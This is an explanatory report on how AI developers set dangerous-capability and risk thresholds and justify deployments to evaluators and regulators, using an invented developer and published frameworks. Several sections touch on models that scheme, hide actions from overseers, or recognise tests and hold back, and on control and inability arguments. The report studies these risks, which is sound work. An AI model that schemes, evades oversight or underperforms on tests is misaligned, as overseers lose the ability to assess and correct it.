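# Justifying AI Safety Thresholds and Deployment Decisions to External Reviewers

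## Who has to justify what, and to whom

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a pathogen or breaking into the control systems of a power grid. Each company decides in advance what level of ability it regards as dangerous, compares each new model with that level, and then decides who may use the model and with what protections. When this practice began in 2023, companies answered mostly to themselves for these choices. By late 2026, evaluators, government institutes and legislators were all asking them to justify both the levels they set and the decisions they made.

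### The threshold and the decision

Thresholds and deployment decisions need separate justifications. A threshold is a general rule that the developer writes before anyone knows how the next model will score. A deployment decision concerns one model, with particular safeguards, going to particular users. A developer can apply a badly chosen threshold perfectly. If the threshold is far above the point where models become dangerous, a score below it gives a reviewer very little evidence that the model is safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) therefore hold in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a developer has to show that it followed its own policy and explain why following the policy keeps the risk acceptable.

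Agreement that risk is low does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a review of risk alone would have missed.

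"Deployment" covers several different acts, and a justification for one doesn't automatically carry over to another. A developer may use a model internally, open it to selected customers, offer it to the public through an app or a programming interface (API), or publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A company can withdraw API access or tighten a filter overnight, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, and anyone who has them can try to remove the protections. Internal use is not obviously the mildest option. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in its section on models that act against their developers' intentions, rates catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company.

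### The terms

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve company policies, nine of which contain thresholds of this general kind.

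A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a developer, regulator or society will accept. For example, Buhl and colleagues describe a threshold under which the chance that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. Testers can at least hope to measure a system's capabilities, but people care about its risk, and any inference from capability to risk needs its own support.

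Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do. One example is a second AI system that monitors how customers use the model and flags suspected misuse to staff.

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has an objective (often a risk threshold), arguments that the system meets the objective, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. For a weak model, the case can be as simple as experts naming the abilities that a catastrophe would require and tests showing that the model lacks them.

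In a risk report, a developer states how much risk its models pose and why it considers that risk acceptable. The report can cover many models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out eight claims and a list of limitations. One supporting claim is based on the company's experience with its earlier models. This type of argument becomes very important once developers have a history to cite.

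Marginal risk is what a model adds to the risk that already exists, and absolute risk is the total. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious biological attack is 10 in 10,000, and ten developers in turn release models that each add 1 in 10,000. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the ten releases together have doubled the absolute risk.

Developers often state thresholds in terms of uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task over what they could do without it. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline. OpenAI's policy compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's uses a world without generative AI, so a competitor's recent release does not reduce the measured uplift. Meta's policy depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, which seems to let other available models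 count. The same test score could meet one developer's threshold but not another's.

### How outsiders came into it

Anthropic published the first company safety framework, an organisation-wide policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 and notes that most such measures remained voluntary.

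That same year, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons. Until then, a developer could usually argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous. These developers instead had to argue that their safeguards worked, which is harder for outsiders to assess because much of the evidence is in the company's own systems. Bengio and colleagues also report that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence of safety.

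Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced regular risk reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, praised the reports' transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request external review of the reports and approve the reviewers. Pressure rose again in the autumn, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers had not expected. That September, six developers pledged outside assessment in a voluntary White House accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that they had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, with no deadline for finishing the audits.

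### The reviewers and what they receive

A contracted evaluator tests a model by agreement with its developer, sometimes for a fee and sometimes only for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer, who can send the model inputs and read its outputs. They also get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for one model and received four. A voluntary standard among evaluators says at least twenty business days are often necessary.

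A few evaluators have far more access. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Access can also differ between two reviews by the same organisation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's internal report. For another METR assessment that autumn, Anthropic supplied internal data over about eleven weeks and let staff give interviews, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers need to know what the reviewer saw before they can decide how much weight to give the verdict.

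An independent auditor checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including internal use of models and how managers make safety decisions, with access to staff and confidential records. They wrote in January 2026 that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wants companies to make their evidence about risk public.

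Brundage and colleagues object that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for private access, saying that some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. That seems right, but private access mainly helps an auditor find out whether the company has described its evidence honestly, and it does not supply the missing standard for judging that evidence.

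Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart CAISI, test models before release. Some developers have given them deeper access than most private evaluators get, including internal documents and the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But the institutes depend on developers' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that the UK institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and the company disagree.

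A regulator receives what the law requires a developer to file or publish, and can enforce that requirement. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish how they define and assess their thresholds. Academics without an agreement have only the public record: frameworks, redacted risk reports, and the system cards that accompany new models. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, for instance, uses publicly available evidence to analyze how companies respond to evaluations. An academic can spot a gap in the reasoning or a contradiction between two documents, but will probably never learn of a bad result that the company left out.

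### One release, step by step

Suppose a developer, Larch, wants to offer a new model to the public through an API. The company and all its numbers are invented.

Larch begins with a test in which forty people with science degrees plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Twenty have the model and the other twenty have only a web browser. The group with the model gets 44% of the steps right on average, and the other group gets 30%. A reviewer can already question whether the testers used good enough prompts and tools to draw out everything the model can do, and whether the model recognised the test and held back. The sample is also small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the model group's average runs from about 35% to 53%.

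The next step is to compare the score with the threshold. Larch's policy sets the threshold at 50%, with a ten-point safety margin for error and change, so any score of 40% or more triggers safeguards. The model scored 44%, so it needs them. The reviewer can challenge the rule itself by asking what connects half the steps of a stand-in procedure to a real weapon. The reviewer can also object that ten points barely covers the sampling error, which leaves almost nothing for the better prompting techniques that users will find next year.

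Larch adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, monitors accounts, and tightens security around the weights. It hires people to attack the filter, and they get through in 3 of 200 attempts, or 1.5%. At that rate, someone who tries 100 times has about a 78% chance of getting through at least once, if attempts are independent. A reviewer would also ask how skilled the hired attackers were and how long they had.

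Now Larch writes its safety case. The objective is a risk threshold, the evidence comes from the trial and the attacks on the filter, and the scope is API access with the filter switched on. Larch also cites the precedent that its previous model ran behind the same filter for eleven months without any known misuse. The reviewer may find that nothing in the document connects a 1.5% failure rate to the probability in the objective. The precedent is also open to doubt, because a weaker model gave attackers less to gain, and "known" misuse depends on how hard anyone looked. A specific doubt that would undermine a step in the case if left unanswered is called a defeater.

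An outside evaluator then has ten days to review the document, two pages of which Larch has blacked out. The evaluator can object to those conditions and, if the contract allows it, publish a list of what it could not check. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) proposes a process in which reviewers either return the case to its writer with feedback or pass it on to the decision-maker, who can also reject it.

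Larch's board approves the release. An outsider can still object if the board has left a defeater unanswered or approved something outside the argument's scope, such as downloadable weights, where the argument can't rely on the filter. An evaluator can at most publish the objection, but an authority with the legal power can halt the release.

Approval is temporary. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer builds in a buffer for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and has to write a new safety case once real improvements have used it up.

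### Right answer, poor argument

Larch's model may be harmless. If so, the conclusion of its safety case is true, even though a forty-person trial and a leaky filter did little to establish it.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. The argument relied on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the results gave little information about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only that evidence, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

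A reviewer has to judge the reasoning behind a risk estimate, because they can rarely check the estimate by waiting to see what happens. If the true chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, any given year has a 99% chance of passing without one, compared with 99.99% if the true chance is 0.01%. One quiet year therefore hardly helps to tell the two apart, although the first risk is a hundred times the second.

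The developer will also use its method again. A survey too coarse to detect danger can give the same reassuring result for a harmless model and a dangerous one, and nobody will notice the fault while the models stay harmless. Worse, the next safety case can cite a poorly supported approval as precedent and reach the same conclusion without enough evidence.

A careful argument from the best available evidence can also reach a false conclusion, and a reviewer who accepted it did not necessarily do a bad job. A useful review therefore gives separate verdicts on the risk and the argument, as METR did with the February report.

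## How developers justify where a threshold is set

To defend its 50% threshold, Larch, the invented developer, would need to explain how much risk is acceptable and how that risk translates into a test score. Real developers have published a good deal about the dangers their thresholds are meant to catch, but much less about why they set a threshold at one level rather than slightly higher or lower.

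### From a tolerable risk to a capability limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to use a risk threshold. One is to apply it directly to a decision. The developer estimates the risk of releasing a particular model and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. Industries that have risk thresholds usually use them this way.

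Alternatively, the developer can derive a capability threshold from the risk threshold. It decides how much risk it will accept, then builds a risk model that traces the steps from a capability to a harm. For example, an AI model gives laboratory advice, a group makes a pathogen, the group releases it, and people die. The developer sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk, given the safeguards in place, would exceed the accepted limit. Testers then only have to measure capability. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to decide whether power plants in general need a new protective measure.

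Koessler and colleagues favour the second use for now because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and experts understand poorly why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on how many people want to commit an attack and how competent they are. Even when a capability threshold is derived from a risk threshold, they want the risk threshold to inform the choice without dictating it. A company might estimate that it needs a stricter capability threshold and still keep the old one, because it distrusts the estimate or because the capability brings large benefits.

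That seems reasonable while the estimates are this poor, but it gives companies a lot of discretion. A company that can overrule its own calculation should at least show a reviewer the calculation and its reasons for overruling it.

One reason to set a risk threshold is consistency. If a developer measures biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can check that it isn't being strict about one and lax about the other. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that can't move the limit has more reason to produce a low risk estimate. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, and asking different assessors about different steps of an attack so that no one person controls the final figure.

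### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that small groups make 5 serious attempts a year to build and use a biological weapon, and that without AI each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is then 5 in 100,000. If the developer will tolerate an added risk of 10 in 100,000 a year, the total can rise to 15 in 100,000. The developer can therefore accept a model that multiplies an attacker's chance of success by up to 3.

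Now suppose there are 50 attempts a year. The risk without AI is 50 in 100,000 and may rise to 60, so the model may multiply the chance of success by only 1.2. The developer tolerates exactly as much added risk as before, and the model is the same. In general, for chances this small:

largest acceptable uplift = 1 + tolerated added risk ÷ (attempts per year × unaided chance of success)

The unaided chance of success is at least as hard to know as the number of attempts. If it could be ten times higher or lower, the largest acceptable uplift varies like this:

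| Unaided chance per attempt | 5 attempts a year | 50 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 1.02 |

A developer can use the same risk threshold to justify a capability threshold at a 21-fold improvement or at a 2% improvement. A developer that wanted a permissive threshold could choose the inputs in the top left corner of the table and cite an expert who found them plausible, without falsifying any tests.

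Breaking the attack into steps makes the estimate easier to examine, but small errors in each step multiply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. If an attacker who has completed the previous stage has a 10% chance of completing the next, and the same chance at the first, the chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000, as in the example. If a model raises the chance at each stage from 10% to 12.5%, the overall chance slightly more than triples. With 50 attempts a year, even a rise to 10.4% at each stage is too much, and no practical test could distinguish 10.4% from 10%.

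The example also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts. With 5 attempts a year, a model that doubles the chance of success adds 5 in 100,000, which is within the limit. But if the prospect of help also leads five more groups to try, the total rises to 20 in 100,000. The model has then added 15 in 100,000, which is over the limit.

Safeguards raise the acceptable uplift. Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, but filters and account checks leave only one attacker in ten with any useful help. The acceptable uplift for that tenth goes back up to 3. This holds only if the attackers who get past the safeguards are no more dangerous than the rest, but I expect them to also be better than average at laboratory work.

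A reviewer given a derivation like this should ask for every input and repeat the calculation with the least favourable value in each range. If the threshold is acceptable only when attacks are rare and attackers are incompetent, it depends on a claim about attackers that the developer is poorly placed to make. A government reviewer with access to intelligence could check that claim, and an academic could at least show how much the threshold depends on it.

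### Numbers from other industries

The tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 also needs a justification. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have mainly used three methods to set such limits: looking at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copying limits from other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators seem to have used the second method. Apart from the European railway limit, the figures below come from their review.

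| Activity and harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| European railways: a catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per operating hour |
| UK nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances: 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
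| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the Swiss figure for acceptable risk is 100,000 times stricter than the British one. A developer that promised to be "as safe as other industries" could choose either figure. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit, a one in ten million chance per year of 1,000 deaths, lies between the two.

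The aviation and railway limit is set per operating hour, a unit that suits an aircraft or a signalling system but transfers badly to a model that serves millions of people at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people use a model for 100 million hours a day. If each hour of use counts as an operating hour, the limit would permit about 36 catastrophes a year. If the model counts as one machine that runs all year, the same limit would permit about one catastrophe in 114,000 years.

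It is also hard to decide what area and period a threshold should cover. American nuclear regulators assess individual risk for people within 1 mile of a plant and societal risk for people within 50 miles, but someone can use an AI model to attack a target anywhere. An annual limit fits the business calendar, but a group may need several years to develop a biological weapon, so a twelve-month assessment could miss the harm.

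The evidence differs even more. An engineer can test a brake component until it fails and estimate how often that happens, but nobody can do this with a terrorist group, which will also change its methods when a safeguard stops it. A developer can write "one in a billion" into its policy, but it cannot currently show that it meets that figure.

Comparing benefits doesn't settle where to set the threshold either. Maritime regulators used aviation to work out how much benefit should justify a given risk of death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's potential benefits, such as basic scientific advances. It would also overstate the benefit of a product that earns a lot but does the public little good.

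Some of the methods behind the numbers are more useful than the numbers themselves. American launch regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a combined limit of 1 in 10,000, which is about the same total. An AI developer with separate thresholds for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control should also add up the risks it allows, because the total may be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable.

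Many industries also set two limits on risk. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit. If the risk is between the two, the operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. With a single limit, a developer has no reason to reduce risk further once the risk is just below the limit.

### The thresholds in force

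To justify a threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI describe a dangerous capability and explain what it could lead to. Neither company derives its thresholds from a published probability of harm.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's first thresholds in biology are nearly the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026 version, effective 8 July) largely keeps its 2025 threshold for helping people with basic technical training, but limits it to known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers much the same help to novices. OpenAI justifies it by arguing that a model able to give such help would make terrorist attacks with known agents more likely and more frequent.

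Anthropic and OpenAI define and justify their second thresholds differently. Anthropic's is reached if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to recruit, and so develop a new weapon with consequences on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's reason is that scarce expertise is now the main barrier to such weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is reached when a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. OpenAI argues that the result could be millions of deaths, with few defences available to society. A full justification would need both Anthropic's account of what stops attackers today and OpenAI's account of how bad an attack would be, as well as some estimate of how likely anyone is to try.

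Both companies give numbers for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic fears that rapid progress would quickly bring on every other threat, and OpenAI fears that it would outpace the company's ability to oversee its systems. Both fears are sensible, but neither is a reason to choose two or five in particular. The baselines also differ, so a reviewer can't conclude from the smaller multiple that Anthropic's threshold is stricter.

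The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came closer to defining thresholds in terms of risk. It set its first biological threshold at the point where a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm combines probability with severity, which are the right quantities to consider. But the framework gives no figures for either, so an outsider can't reproduce the judgement.

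OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet European and Californian rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Yet the upper two biological tiers in the second document repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived the thresholds from the harm it wanted to prevent, a much smaller harm would normally have led to a lower threshold. There may be a good reason for keeping them the same, such as the same capability enabling attacks of both sizes, but OpenAI would need to explain it.

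A developer also has to justify which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a research list, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully outside classified settings. That is a fair reason for OpenAI's limited testing, but it isn't evidence that the models lack these capabilities, so a reviewer with security clearance might want to examine them first.

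### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the code must describe how it decides whether a risk is acceptable and justify that method. For each large-scale, or "systemic", risk it identifies, the developer must normally define measurable tiers based on model capabilities. It may add estimates of risk or of the model's tendency to misbehave. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

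The developer must then explain how using the tiers keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable, much as Buhl and colleagues ask. But the code contains no figure for acceptable risk, and a developer may express its estimates in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely", so a company could comply without doing anything like the calculation in the worked example.

The measure also requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to draw out everything the model can do, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and safeguards that attackers get around. The European Commission lets the developer choose the size of the margin, as long as the developer shows that it is appropriate. The report on each model must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

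Anthropic's experience suggests why a fixed margin is hard to require. Its first policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with gains in training efficiency. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to predict the right buffer with confidence. It also admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. OpenAI describes using a different kind of margin, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it. This approach doesn't require predicting future gains, but it does depend on how hard the company tries to rule the capability out and how much evidence it accepts as enough.

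OpenAI applied the rule to its Astra model in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

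The case shows why it is useful to require a tier that the model has not reached. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework has the same wording as the Critical threshold. Astra reached that level, so OpenAI would have to add a higher cyber tier to satisfy Measure 4.1 for that model. Without one, a much more dangerous successor would fall in the same tier as Astra.

For a few specified risks, including harmful manipulation, the code does not let developers replace tiers with other criteria. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets out no tiers for it in the public version of its framework. It argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but a regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI to provide the tiers or justify leaving them out.

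### Poor marks, and a defence of starting anyway

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The most common gaps included the lack of any quantitative limit on risk and the lack of capability thresholds for pausing development.

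These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could raise its score by adding a poorly justified number, and one with careful private analysis could score badly. The missing risk thresholds still matter a great deal, because a developer can't derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold it hasn't set.

Other criticism concerns how sure a company must be before it goes ahead. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that this was a weak commitment without a stated level of assurance. It also raised concerns about the cyber threshold and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

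OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company was still writing those safeguards when Astra approached the threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models, put its largest planned run on hold, and needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Some Astra training continued under the new controls. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

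The threshold came without a finished plan, which one can read as a failure. But it also made the company stop and examine the issue, and the company might not have done so otherwise. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended early commitments on roughly these grounds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He argued that companies should commit, before the science is settled, to protections that take effect if a model gains a given capability. He reasoned that AI may advance faster than a careful process can produce mature standards, and that companies learn what works by trying to follow imperfect rules and revising them.

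The argument is persuasive about starting, but it helps less in judging a particular revision, because a company may have found the threshold badly drawn or merely inconvenient. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently to a checkpoint, after concluding that the original level did not call for stronger safeguards. It added a threshold for AI research the same year, split it in two in 2025, and revised the wording in April and July 2026. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors offset this, because Anthropic reasons that overall progress might then continue at the same pace.

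Anthropic published a coherent reason for the change, but the change also narrowed the threshold as the company's models were getting close to it. In February, Anthropic had already written that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed the earlier AI research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It responded by committing to publish sabotage risk reports for more capable models, whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

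When a developer revises a threshold, a reviewer can't tell from the new wording alone whether the change came from better understanding or from pressure to release. Testing the current model against both the old and new thresholds would help. If the model could be released under either one, the revision made no difference to that decision. If it could be released only under the new one, the developer is relying on the revision to justify the release, and its reasons for the change need as much scrutiny as the test results.

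## How a safety case argues for deployment and how outsiders test it

After setting its thresholds, a developer still has to argue that a particular model, used in a particular way, keeps the risk acceptable. Larch did not fully make this argument, because its safety case did not connect the filter's failure rate to the limit on risk.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety engineers often break a safety case down into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The top-level claim covers the whole decision, for example that customers cannot use the model to make a weapon. The developer splits it into narrower claims until each is small enough to support with evidence, such as a test result. The arguments must explain why the narrower claims together justify the broader one, and why each result supports its claim.

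Larch could have started to fill its gap with a claim about monitoring. Suppose its staff suspend any account after five blocked requests. At a failure rate of 1.5% per attempt, an attacker has about a 7% chance of getting through before the suspension, compared with 78% over 100 attempts. A reviewer can check the step's assumptions that attempts are independent and that a suspended attacker stays suspended. A doubt about either is a defeater. Larch can answer it with more evidence or narrow the claim so the doubt no longer applies. If neither works, Larch can admit that some risk remains and explain why it accepts that risk.

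In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers first set the scope of the safety case by specifying which system it covers, who uses that system, with what tools and for how long. The developer then replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting, assesses the harm each part of the system could do alone, and then assesses what the parts could do together. A developer could easily neglect this last step, because it may run millions of copies of a model but test them one at a time.

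### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for safety into four types:

- In an inability argument, the developer holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions.
- In a control argument, the developer holds that measures around the system, such as monitoring, would prevent a catastrophe even if the system or its users tried to cause one.
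- In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause a catastrophe and holds that it reliably behaves as intended.
- In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that judge the system safe, having first shown that these advisers are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. An inability argument is attractive while it holds, because the developer doesn't have to know what the model is trying to do or how well the safeguards work. But the people looking for routes to harm must be about as resourceful as real attackers, and the model must fail the test tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them. The model must also stay incapable for the whole period the case covers.

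### Reasons and the conditions under which they fail

A developer that signs the EU code of practice must include much of this in its report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's text, the report must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The developer must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether external evaluators or anyone else outside the company influenced the decision.

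The code doesn't require a safety case by name, but a developer that had written a good one could reuse most of it. The list of conditions is in effect a list of defeaters that the developer can foresee. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include the occurrence of a listed condition, new tools for the model, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and research that casts doubt on the tests. If the developer deliberately changes the model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

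This is more useful when the developer lists specific events that the company will know about in advance and that a regulator can ask about, such as "if we let the model keep memories between sessions." A condition like "if the model proves more dangerous than we thought" applies to any justification and would never prompt anyone to check.

### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims that its developers had not intended, which researchers call scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise it as unusually explicit, compared with most public justifications, about its structure, its dependence on tests and some of its own possible defeaters. The argument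 has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth means the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means that a model knows facts about itself and the setting it runs in, can use them towards a goal, and looks for more. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. A model that lacks either ability couldn't succeed even if it tried, so reviewers don't need to find out whether it would want to.

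DeepMind supported the first premise for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to sabotage it. For situational awareness, DeepMind cited research by others. It supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, on which the model mostly did poorly.

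### How doubt accumulates

An argument of this form can justify more confidence than either of its parts alone. Suppose, hypothetically, that the tests leave a reviewer 90% sure that the model lacks the necessary stealth and 80% sure that it lacks the necessary awareness. If the two are independent, the chance that the model has both is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the chance that it lacks at least one is 0.98.

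But the tests don't show whether scheming requires both abilities. If the reviewer is 80% sure of that premise, and this doubt is independent of the others, the argument supports only 0.8 × 0.98 = 78.4% confidence in its conclusion.

The remaining 21.6% is the chance that the argument fails. The chance of severe harm could be much lower, because the model might still lack the means to do damage or have no harmful aims. The developer would need separate evidence for either, since the argument gives no reassurance if it fails. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over a deployment as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, and an argument with a 21.6% chance of failing is very far from establishing a risk that low on its own.

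Reviewers can also use this arithmetic to decide which part of the case to examine most closely. If DeepMind's testers made their tests perfect, support for the conclusion would rise from 0.784 to just 0.8. Good reasons to raise confidence in the first premise from 80% to 95% would increase it to 0.931. But tests are easier to run than premises are to investigate, so a developer may well keep improving the tests even though they need it least.

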